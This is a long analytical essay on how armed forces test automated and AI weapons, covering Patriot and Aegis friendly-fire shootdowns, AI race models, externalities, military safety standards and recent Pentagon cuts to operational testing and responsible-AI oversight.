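People in the Army knew about the weaknesses beforehand. Aircraft carry an IFF (identification friend or foe) device, which answers a coded radio query to show that they are friendly. It performed "very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was "puzzled" that nobody had ever had the resolve to fix it. Operational tests had also shown that Patriot misclassified targets. According to Hawley, the developers never fully corrected this, and the crews' training didn't warn them about it. The developers assumed that operators would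 compensate for the software's mistakes, but nobody ever tested whether they could.

The crews had little chance of doing so, as they had less than 10 seconds to decide about the Tornado. Army investigators criticised their training for its "rote drills", and the Army often gave key posts to inexperienced people. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 had also encouraged a culture of "trusting the system without question". The Board thought that largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft.

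Putting a person in charge of the final decision didn't solve the problem. Breaking Defense reported that the F/A-18 shootdown came after the Army had introduced measures to put people firmly in control. Hawley later concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

### How the Navy supervised Aegis

The Navy's Aegis system does a similar job for warships. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compared the two for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. On both systems, the crew can identify each radar contact themselves or let the software do it. The software can also pick out threats for the crew to engage, or fire by itself unless someone stops it. The two services used these options quite differently.

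| | Army's Patriot | Navy's Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Operating mode | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Training and doctrine favoured decisions by the crew |
| Identifying a contact | Mostly the software, with a very small crew in a van | Several qualified officers and sailors, even in autonomous modes |
| Training | Drills that taught operators to trust the software | Manuals that warned of faulty equipment and stressed the crew's responsibility |
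| Notable failure | Crews accepted a wrong classification (2003) | A crew misread a correct one (1988) |

The Navy's failure killed far more people. Nearly 300 died in 1988 when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had been warned of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, USS Stark, a year earlier.

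Kahn and colleagues describe the Army's approach as a bias towards the system and the Navy's as a bias towards the human. Neither approach prevented disaster, and there have been too few shootdowns to tell which is safer. The two systems also faced different threats, and a ballistic missile leaves a crew very little time to think. Even the Navy's approach relied on a default when time ran out. A 1991 training manual said that the IFF equipment might well be faulty, but that crews who could get no correct reply and had little time "must assume that the contact is an enemy".

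Another Aegis ship shot down one of the Navy's own jets in December 2024. The cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook an F/A-18 returning to its carrier for a Houthi cruise missile. The jet's two crew members ejected just before the missile struck. A second missile passed within one or two plane lengths of another jet, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship's IFF (identification friend or foe) system had failed repeatedly during the deployment, and the sailors on watch didn't know that it wasn't working. They also had little practice with the rest of the carrier group, which the Gettysburg had accompanied for only seven of the previous 45 days. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

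### Does self-interest produce care?

If armed forces test for their own reasons, they should take the most care over reliability and friendly fire. The Navy's response to the Gettysburg incident fits this prediction. Investigators held the captain responsible, and the Navy replaced him little more than a month later. It also found that the IFF software problem affected many other ships, spent more than $55 million on fixing Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. But it did all this only after the shootdown. More than 30 of its warships had fought in the same campaign, many with the same fault.

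Patriot fits the prediction less well. The Army had evidence of a fault that could kill people on its own side, but did not fix it before it killed some of them. In 2006 the Army tested an upgrade meant to correct the problems of 2003, and Hawley's team found that friendly-fire errors were still "all-too-frequent". Those who requested the upgrade's release mostly ignored these errors. About a decade after the shootdowns, DOT&E reported that training "remains inadequate" to prepare operators for complex engagements.

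One possible reason is that "own side" includes groups that face different risks. If an Army battery misses a ballistic missile, soldiers at or near the battery may die, whereas if it fires at a friendly aircraft, the victims fly for the Air Force, the Navy or an ally. A miss therefore harmed the Army more directly than a false positive did. This is an inference from who was at risk, and the Board's published summary doesn't discuss it.

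Armed forces also tolerate more accidents than most employers. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, and accidents of all kinds caused nearly a third of deaths in service, according to Scharre. Commanders regard some deaths in training and trials as an unavoidable part of preparing for war. The American submarine force is an exception, with an extremely low accident rate. The Soviet and Russian submarine force has had a much higher rate, although its sailors had just as much reason to want a safe boat. A crew's wish to survive evidently isn't enough unless it leads to maintenance, training and tests.

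### Buyers and users

The people who buy a weapon are usually not the ones who fight with it. A programme manager has to keep to a budget and a schedule, and may have moved to another job by the time troops discover the faults.

The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, shows the danger of skipping tests. Short of time, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of vortex ring state, a condition in which a rotor sinks into its own downwash and loses lift. In April 2000 an Osprey entered this condition and crashed, killing 19 service members. Scharre recounts the programme manager saying that "meeting a funding deadline was more important" than completing the tests.

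Buyers and engineers may also misjudge how troops will use a system. In 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a Scud because of a software fault, and the missile killed 28 Americans in their barracks, according to a government audit quoted by The Register (2004). The software tracked missiles less accurately the longer it ran. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, recounts that specialists knew of the fault and had written a correction. They didn't treat it as urgent because they doubted that anyone would run the computer for so long without restarting it, though the soldiers could have told them that crews did.

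Congress responded to this conflict of interest by creating DOT&E in 1983, after trouble with the Bradley, an armoured vehicle that couldn't carry as many soldiers as the Army required. William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Biden, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that an honest account of the tests may not come from "the program management, or the people that built it" (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, 2025). Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, agreed that the office adds value, but called it "burdensome" and thought some reduction might make sense. Congress would have had much less need for such an office if the people who buy weapons reliably acted on soldiers' interest in good ones.

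### Errors that users don't feel

The argument from self-interest also implies that armed forces will take less care when their errors hurt other people. The family of a civilian killed by mistake may have no one to ask for an explanation, whereas a pilot who loses a wingman to friendly fire will demand one.

The argument also implies that armed forces will take less care over errors that show up late or not at all. Horowitz accepts this limit. He isn't very worried about an unreliable drone swarm, because the officer who launches it would have to answer for the result. He worries more about senior leaders trusting AI too much when they use tools such as the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence for commanders and may increasingly recommend decisions. The procedures, training and incentives that discipline troops in the field "don't necessarily apply to senior leaders", he told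 Schneider. A general who follows a bad recommendation may be hundreds of miles from the fighting, and may never find out that another plan would have saved lives.

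## The case that competition and costs borne by others lead to too little care

Critics of military AI give two further reasons to expect too little care, and they often treat them as one. The first is that rival countries each cut testing because the other might, which leaves both less safe than they wanted to be. The second is that the people who decide how much to test are often not the people who get hurt. These problems need different remedies, because two rivals could agree to slow down and still neglect civilians in a war zone, and a country with no rival could neglect them too.

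### The race model

Much of the writing on rivalry goes back to a game in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

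A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its hostility to the rival, which ranges from 0, when the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose country A has a capability of 0.8, country B has 0.5, each knows the other's capability, and hostility is 0.5. If A starts with full precautions, its score (capability minus precautions) is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so B can overtake it by cutting its own precautions to just under 0.7. That gives B about a 70% chance of success, worth about 0.7 to B, whereas letting A win safely is worth 0.5. B therefore cuts its precautions, A cuts its own to stay ahead, and they continue until B no longer gains by overtaking.

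They stop when A's safety level reaches 0.6. To win from there, B would have to lower its own safety level to 0.3, which would be worth 0.3 to B. Letting A win is worth the same, since it gives B a 60% chance of an outcome it values at 0.5. So A wins, with a 40% chance of disaster.

Both countries would have preferred A to win with full precautions. A would have got 1 instead of 0.6, and B 0.5 instead of 0.3. But full precautions are too risky for A unless it trusts B not to overtake it.

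In general, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by the hostility (here 0.3 ÷ 0.5), up to a maximum of 1. More hostility therefore makes the race more dangerous. If *e* rises to 1, A's safety level falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. A closer race is also more dangerous. If hostility stays at 0.5 but the lead is only 0.1, the chance of disaster is 80%.

More rivals usually add to the danger. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*), where *n* is the number of teams. When *µ* and *e* are both 1, each team chooses 0.5 if there are two teams and 0.2 if there are five, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

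Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about rivals also raises the risk. If those two teams learn each other's capabilities, the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because they often discover that they are close in capability.

That last result depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops this assumption and applies the game to dangerous military technology. In this version, a higher score only improves a country's chances, by an amount that depends on how decisive the race is. A country that is 0.3 ahead after subtracting its precautions wins about 65% of the time when the paper's measure of decisiveness is 2, and almost always when it is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Races are riskier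 when countries know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, but only if the races are highly decisive. In other races, countries that discover a wide gap take more care, and this outweighs the corner-cutting by countries that discover a narrow one.

They cite the American atomic bomb project as an example of how not knowing a rival's progress can lead to risk-taking. Some of its physicists feared that a test might ignite the atmosphere, and Edward Teller privately urged a delay for more calculations. The project went ahead partly because the government didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

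*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a country trailing in a technology will usually wait until it catches up before using a risky version, but a very hostile country that is only slightly behind will take the risk. The paper also finds that making a technology safer can backfire, because countries may then field versions they would otherwise not have used.

### A race game with real players

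In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a racing game in pairs. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

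The experimenters predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people who liked taking risks would play less safely. The results supported neither prediction. The experimenters then searched the data for other patterns and found that players copied each other. In their fullest statistical model, an unsafe choice by the opponent raised a player's odds of choosing unsafely in the next round by about 80%. Players who were behind also took more risks, but this result was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis.

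The copying fits the race model well, but the experimenters found these patterns after their predictions had failed, so somebody should test the patterns again. Every player also had an opponent, so the experiment can't show how much risk people would have taken without one. And a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the disaster in the race model hurts everyone.

### Where armed forces differ from the model

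The race model assumes a single prize that settles everything, which may suit a race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials in such a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. But the model doesn't suit drones or targeting software. In Ukraine, each new type of drone has given its owner an advantage for some months, until the other side found a way to counter it.

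Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that military AI has no finish line, and they think that leads in AI don't last long. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. They accept that a few countries and firms have kept their leads for decades in stealth aircraft and the machines that print advanced chips, because those depend on factories and hard-won manufacturing skill. An AI that could improve itself might also give its owner a lasting lead, though Arbel and Tokson expect bottlenecks in hardware and electricity to slow it.

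A smaller prize makes restraint more attractive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the winner's advantage as a variable, *W*, so that a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*. A country that races has an 85% chance of avoiding disaster. If two evenly matched countries both hold back, each can expect 1 − *W*/2. If one of them races instead, it can expect at most 0.85, even if racing guarantees that it wins. So when *W* is below 0.3, each country does better by holding back, provided it trusts the other to do the same.

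The model also treats precautions only as something that slows development. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes the same assumption when it describes the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country that pauses for safety falls behind, so every country cuts safety to the minimum. This is only partly true for weapons because, as Horowitz argued, an unsafe weapon doesn't work well, so some of what the model counts as safety is part of performance.

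A failed system also gives its owner no advantage. In the model, a disaster is worth nothing to the winner or the loser, but a faulty missile weakens only the side that fired it. Suppose instead that when the winner's system fails, the other country does as well as if it had won. B then has a reason to wait and see whether A fails. If A's safety level is *s*, waiting is worth 1 − 0.5*s* to B and overtaking is worth *s* − 0.3. These are equal when *s* is about 0.87, so A can take far more precautions before B is tempted to overtake.

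| A's lead | Hostility | Chance of failure if it ruins both countries | Chance of failure if it harms only the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 40% | 13% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 70% | 35% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 80% | 27% |

Rivalry still makes both countries cut corners, but much less. The argument from rivalry is therefore strongest for accidents that would harm both sides, such as a false warning that starts a war, and weakest for weapons whose failures would mainly harm the country that owns them.

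Rivalry could also gradually reduce human oversight. Paul Scharre expects militaries to hand more decisions to machines because machines react faster. Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, asked what the United States would do if its competitors went "to Terminators" that made bad decisions but made them faster. In financial markets, algorithms that trade in milliseconds have caused sudden crashes. Exchanges now halt trading automatically when prices move too violently, but nobody can halt a war that way. Scharre also thinks, however, that the change would take decades and that most American officers want to keep people in control.

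### Is it an arms race?

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) argues that military AI doesn't meet the usual definition of an arms race. It uses political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires two or more comparable rivals to increase military spending abnormally fast at the same time because of pressure from each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4–5% a year after inflation and arms-race growth at more than 10%. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon had spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of its budget.

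He hadn't changed his mind by October 2025, when he told Luisa Rodriguez of the podcast 80,000 Hours that AI's share was about 1%. "That's not even a priority," he said. He prefers to call the contest between America and China an "adoption competition". In his view, it means little that the best American models are 6 to 12 months ahead of the best Chinese ones if the American military is five or ten years behind the frontier, because the outcome depends on which military learns to use the technology well.

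In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for an office that tries out drones and other autonomous systems with American commandos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). That is about 240 times the $225.9 million the office had the year before, and 3.6% of the whole request. Not all of it is for AI. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that officials described a similar sum, $53.6 billion, as money for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics".

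The full $1.5 trillion request was 42% larger than the previous budget, far above Wallace's threshold. But $350 billion of it depended on a separate budget bill. Without that money, growth would be about 9% before inflation, just short of the threshold. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* calls the committee's recommendation the largest ever annual investment of its kind after inflation, yet puts it at only 3.22% of national output, well below the Cold War average. Wallace's definition also requires a second country whose spending is rising abnormally for the same reason. Scharre's objection is weaker than it was in 2021, but one American budget request doesn't refute it.

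Scharre thinks that militaries could cut corners even without an arms race, so the dispute over the term matters less than it seems to. He describes the situation as a security dilemma, in which the steps one country takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. Leaders who believe they are in a race to field AI may skip tests, whatever the budgets show, so he advises governments not to talk about an "AI arms race". Arbel and Tokson go further and argue that such talk can create the race it describes, because each side takes the other's haste as proof of hostile intent. Hegseth's statement that "speed wins" is an example of such talk.

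*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the claim by defenders of racing that falling behind is the greater danger to national security. It argues that unrestrained AI would bring new cyberattacks and misinformation in the near term and perhaps systems that nobody controls in the long term. The Pentagon's slow procurement does little to ensure adequate testing. Its F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from first concept to operational deployment, but went into production before its first test flight. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's top acquisition official, called that decision "acquisition malpractice".

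### When outsiders bear the harm

The other argument needs no rival. In the base example, testing removed 15 of expected loss and cost 12 in delay, so it was worthwhile. Now suppose that half of *L* falls on people outside the deployer's organisation, such as civilians who live near a target. If the deployer counts only its own half, the benefit of testing is

0.75 × 0.20 × 50 = 7.5

which is less than 12. The deployer fields the system at once, although society as a whole would test it. Nobody has miscalculated. Economists call a cost of this kind an externality, because it falls on people who had no part in the decision. In this example, the deployer tests only if it bears at least four fifths of the loss.

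But outsiders may bear some of the cost of delay too. If an air-defence system is meant to protect a city, residents go without that protection while the army tests it. If the deployer bears half of both costs, it compares 7.5 with 6 and decides to test, as society would. The argument therefore applies best to systems that help the deployer and endanger other people. It fits targeting software for use abroad much better than air defence at home.

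Laws, publicity and the fear of losing allies can make a deployer give more weight to the harm its AI does to others, but only if someone notices the harm and can trace it to the system, which is hard when the system is secret. The victims can also be people in the deployer's own country. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet biological weapons laboratory and killed people in Sverdlovsk, whose residents had no say in how carefully the laboratory worked.

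Even a conscientious commander may undercount the harm if the tools for measuring it are poor. Israel's military used an algorithm to estimate, from mobile phone data, how many civilians were near a target. It didn't account for phones that were off or out of power, or for children without phones, according to a newspaper investigation cited in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025). Such gaps tend to make *L* look smaller than it is by undercounting harm to people who can't complain to the deployer.

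Officials can also overestimate *D*, which is what a force loses by going without the system. Anyone who exaggerates what the system can do exaggerates that loss too. Abou-Elias and Hartung's *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* argues that such exaggeration has a long history. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon and its contractors said that a single laser-guided bomb could destroy a target, but Congress's auditors found that the air campaign hadn't shown this. For each target destroyed, aircraft had dropped an average of 11 tons of guided munitions and 44 tons of unguided ones. Precision weapons improved a great deal afterwards, so the example is better evidence of early exaggeration than of a failed technology.

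### What military safety standards require

If a deployer can't be trusted to take other people's losses into account, someone else could set a limit on the risk. Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the technology industry, trace the practice of setting such limits to the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr. Starr had worked on the atomic bomb and later developed methods for deciding how safe nuclear power had to be. He proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the risk that people accept in everyday life. He thought that in a democracy, engineers should measure a risk and the public's representatives should decide whether to accept it.

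Under the American military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882, engineers should list the ways a system could cause harm and rate how severe and how likely each one is. They should then eliminate the hazards they can and reduce the risk from the rest. The more serious the remaining risk, the more senior the official who has to accept it, which gives at least one named person a reason to care about harm to others.

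Engineers in many industries also use safety integrity levels, which limit how often a safety function may fail when it is needed. Level 1 allows it to fail 1–10% of those times, and each higher level cuts that tenfold, to 0.001–0.01% at level 4.

The result depends on what counts as a call. If every coalition flight over Iraq in 2003 counts, Patriot's friendly-fire rate was 0.005%, which would fit level 4. If only Patriot's engagements count, the rate was 18%, which would be too high even for level 1. Somebody has to decide which rate matters before any test can show that a system is safe enough.

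A safety case brings this evidence together in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. For a gun that shoots down drones over an airbase, the engineers would first justify a limit on how often it may fire at a friendly aircraft. They would then work out everything that could lead to such a shot, including a broken identification device or a tired operator, and show that the safeguards keep the total risk below the limit. They should also look for evidence that would defeat their argument. The case would not cover the same gun on a ship, where the nearby aircraft and the crew would be different.

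### Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have taken over the vocabulary of this tradition and loosened its meaning, which they call "safety revisionism". Safety engineers use "safety" to mean that a system doesn't harm people or its surroundings, while AI researchers often use it to mean alignment or limits on a model's capabilities.

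They make a similar complaint about the term "safety case". Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to targets "based on a safety case", but engineers need a target first and then use the safety case to show that the system meets it. Other AI developers and researchers have proposed safety cases which argue that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without saying what probability of catastrophe would be unacceptable.

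Khlaaf and Myers West also object to general tests of a model's abilities. An aviation regulator certifies a particular aircraft design for particular conditions, not "vehicles" in general. Similarly, a good score on a set of puzzles is little evidence that a model can pick out targets. They say the Pentagon took a general approach with Task Force Lima, which it set up to find ways of evaluating generative AI. It then replaced the task force with a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

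They worry that officials will hear familiar words, assume that a model has met the familiar standards, and approve it. They add that the companies' standards serve the companies' interests, because a loose limit lets them sell sooner while soldiers and civilians bear the risk. An arms race then becomes the excuse for accepting those standards. This connects the section's two arguments, because fear of a rival leads the public to let suppliers choose how much risk other people should run.

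The best reply is that the established methods were never good enough for AI. A RAND study that Congress ordered in 2019 found the Pentagon's testing "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". According to Scharre, the National Security Commission on AI, a later official inquiry, concluded that AI would need "an entirely new type" of testing. A safety case has to list the ways a system can fail, and nobody can list them all for a large language model. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves say that AI brings "an intractable number of risks". General tests of a model's abilities may reveal dangers that nobody would think to look for when testing a single use, but they can't replace tests of that use.

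Khlaaf and Myers West could answer that the military shouldn't use a system to choose targets if nobody can show that it is safe enough to do so. That answer is strong for lethal uses but weaker for a program that drafts memos, where most errors do little damage.

Their evidence for the new language's effects is also fairly thin. They show that companies use the words differently, but not that any official approved a weapon because of the confusion. Hegseth borrowed the companies' word in his phrase "imperfect alignment" and set no limit on how imperfect the alignment could be, but he didn't claim that the systems met the old standards.

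Their refusal to use average human performance as a measure of acceptable risk is harder to defend. They reject it because AI fails in different and less predictable ways, which is a good reason not to rely on the comparison alone. But when a military replaces a human judgment with a machine's, the people at risk need to know which of the two makes fewer fatal mistakes. When the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, its crew was wrong even though the software was right.

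## How much testing the US military does before deployment

Armed forces that test for their own reasons can be expected to keep testing when their leaders tell them to hurry. The Pentagon has been under such pressure since May 2025, when Hegseth cut its operational test office, and in January 2026 he ordered the rapid adoption of AI. GAO has since audited two of the bodies that check new systems, reporting on the test office on 30 June 2026 and on the Pentagon's responsible-AI programme on 14 October.

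### Cuts to the operational test office

In a memo of 27 May 2025, Hegseth told DOT&E to drop any function that was redundant or not required by law. He left it with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader*. He also gave it seven days to end its contractor support, as Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports. That support included the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that manages the Pentagon's raw test data. The institute's president told staff that it couldn't stay the same size without the money, according to a letter obtained by CBS News. GAO found that the stoppage disrupted the testers' access to data for about two months.

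Published estimates of the staff cut range from a half to three quarters because they count different people. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) starts from 126 authorised civilian posts, 20 of them vacant. Air Force Times includes military staff and reports a cut of half, which implies a starting total in the low 90s. GAO's table lists civilian posts by area of warfare, and its first column adds up to only 89.

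| What the count includes | Before the memo | After the cut | After a partial recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts (Military Times, Breaking Defense) | 126 | 30 | 45 |
| Civilian posts by area of warfare (GAO) | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Civilians, military staff and the senior leader (Air Force Times) | Low 90s, by implication | 46 | No figure |

The difference of 37 posts between the counts of 89 and 126 may come from two directorates that the office abolished, because GAO's table follows the office's new structure. The table shows the office back up to 45 posts in January 2026, whereas Military Times gives the date as September 2025.

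The recovery has been uneven. GAO's table shows that the cyber testing team fell from 10 posts to five and then returned to nine, while the land warfare team fell from 19 to four and has regained only one. One of the abolished directorates dealt with emerging technologies, which seem to include AI. Staff also told GAO that the office now lacks expertise in electronic warfare, which matters for testing drones because jamming defeated so many of them in Ukraine.

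The office lost seniority as well as staff. Its deputy directors used to be senior executives, roughly equal in standing to two-star generals. More junior staff now do those jobs while also assessing individual programmes, so they may find it harder to tell a general that a weapon isn't ready.

### Why fewer programmes are under oversight

DOT&E keeps a list of the weapon programmes whose tests it oversees. From fiscal year 2021 to 2024, the list held between 237 and 266 programmes. In 2025 it fell from 265 to 173, a drop of 35%.

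Hegseth's cuts don't explain all of that. Some programmes had finished testing, others had merged or lost their funding, and the office decided that some no longer needed oversight. Neither Military Times nor Breaking Defense gives the number removed for each reason. Programmes finish, merge or lose funding every year, but in earlier years new ones replaced them and the list stayed about the same length. For turnover to explain a fall of 92, an unusual number of programmes would have had to end at once, or the office would have had to stop adding new ones. In an August 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of the armed services committees asked Hegseth about both removals and additions, and how far the loss of staff had led the office to shorten the list.

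The answer matters because the shorter list has offset most of the loss of staff. By GAO's figures, the office had 3.0 programmes per civilian post before the memo (265 ÷ 89), 5.8 just after it (173 ÷ 30) and 3.8 by January 2026 (173 ÷ 45). If all 265 programmes were still on the list, the January figure would have been 5.9. These ratios are crude, since some posts are administrative and a bomber takes more work than a radio. If the removed programmes no longer needed watching, each remaining one gets only somewhat less attention than before. If they did need watching, the office's staff shortage is much worse than the 3.8 figure suggests.

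Staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that the shortage was real, and that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults.

The list also leaves out most fast-track projects. The "middle tier of acquisition" lets the services prototype and field equipment quickly by skipping parts of the usual process. In February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 of these projects, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of them. The law doesn't explicitly place these projects under DOT&E's oversight. The office's staff worry that the services could use the fast track to avoid operational testing, but GAO's published summary cites no case in which one did.

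Losing testers can also make it more sensible to skip a test. In the earlier example, testing removed 75% of the risk and was worth 15, while three months of delay cost 12. If an overstretched office catches only half of the risk, its tests are worth

0.50 × 0.20 × 100 = 10

and the deployer should field the system at once. If the office is just as thorough but takes four months, the delay costs 16 and the answer is the same. An official who cares about the outcome could therefore reasonably skip a test that would have been worth waiting for before the cuts.

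### The responsible-AI plan

DOT&E's list covers weapon programmes, so we can't learn much from its shrinking about how the Pentagon checks its office chatbots. GAO's October audit, *Artificial Intelligence*, covers AI more broadly. It examines "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its efforts to make AI safe and trustworthy. A 2022 plan divided 64 tasks among the department's offices. According to the plan, taking care would speed up adoption, because people adopt a system sooner if they trust it.

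By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks were unfinished, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). That is slow for a plan in its fourth year, but the number of finished tasks doesn't measure how safe the systems are. For example, one of the first tasks the Pentagon finished was to have each service and agency name someone to lead its responsible-AI work, and a service could do that while still having an unreliable targeting program. Finding out whether the plan made systems more trustworthy would require measuring the systems themselves, ideally before and after the plan.

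In February 2026, the division that supports this work had filled only three of its 10 posts, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The Pentagon had by then reported 378 uses of AI, and officials believed the true total was higher.

The council that coordinates the work across the department also stopped meeting from late 2024 until August 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), officials in four parts of the Pentagon ran into problems during the gap that they thought the council could have helped with, and the Air Force had trouble learning what others were doing while it set up its own oversight. GAO warned that the council could stop meeting again because it has no charter setting its duties or meeting schedule.

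Hegseth is only partly to blame for this, because the council stopped meeting before he took office. Officials said they had been busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. In November 2024 the DoD Inspector General reported that the Pentagon's AI office, which runs the responsible-AI programme, was still developing a plan to carry out the department's AI adoption strategy. This kind of neglect can happen even when nobody opposes caution, if everyone has more urgent work to do.

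The Pentagon's AI office already had the job of breaking down barriers to adoption as well as overseeing responsible use. In August 2025 the deputy secretary put it under the research and engineering chief to "drive AI adoption", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Andrew Mapes, an official in the office, said in 2026 that it had refocused on carrying out Hegseth's January 2026 strategy and a national AI plan, as Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reported. The strategy also expanded "Responsible AI" to include using models whose makers place no limits on lawful military use. The absence of such limits doesn't show whether a model works, though it may be sensible for a military to demand it of its suppliers.

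### What ten project teams told the auditors

GAO also asked 10 services, agencies and commands about one AI project each. The projects included software that identifies targets and software that processes surveillance data.

| Question | Answers from the 10 projects |
|---|---|
| Have you identified risks in operational use? | Six had; four had not |
| Do the project's requirements match the Pentagon's responsible-AI principles? | Four said that none did |
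| Will anyone continuously monitor the system's output after deployment? | Seven said yes; three didn't know |

NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) emphasizes the six teams that had identified risks. The four that had not may be more worrying, because a team that looks hard at a new system usually finds some, though some of the projects were at an early stage, which may excuse them. The three teams that didn't know about monitoring matter most to the argument for deploying quickly, because it relies on people noticing faults once a system is in use.

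Some of the obstacles were practical. A Marine Corps respondent said that the responsible-AI tools weren't available on classified systems, and an Air Force respondent complained that companies wouldn't reveal enough about the data and algorithms behind their models. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that the principles came from a memo and weren't binding rules. Nine of the 10 organisations had nonetheless set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, which suggests that at least some people in the services care.

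As GAO cautioned, ten projects can't represent several hundred. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before Hegseth's AI strategy, so it is better evidence of how the Pentagon handled AI before the strategy than of its effects.

### GenAI.mil and the classified networks

Over the same period, the number of people at the Pentagon using commercial AI tools grew from about 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million by June 2026, according to its technology chief, Emil Michael (Rogelberg, 2026, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*). That was about 43% of the workforce. By September, GenAI.mil alone had more than 2 million users in a week.

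On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon also raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry say it didn't add evaluation staff, equipment or legal capacity to match. The number of suppliers isn't a precise guide to the number of tests needed, because Rogelberg's list of the companies that signed agreements that month includes Oracle and the chipmaker Nvidia as well as OpenAI and Google. But each additional model and each update needs its own tests.

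These numbers measure how many people use AI, but there is much less evidence on how well it works for them. Michael said that a report to Congress which used to take 200 hours of staff time now takes five. Another official, Jacob Glassman, said that a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil to write its best report in five years. Both men work for the organisation promoting the tool, and Glassman was repeating the team's opinion of its own work. Congress uses such reports to supervise the Pentagon, so a mistake stated confidently in one would mislead the people responsible for that oversight.

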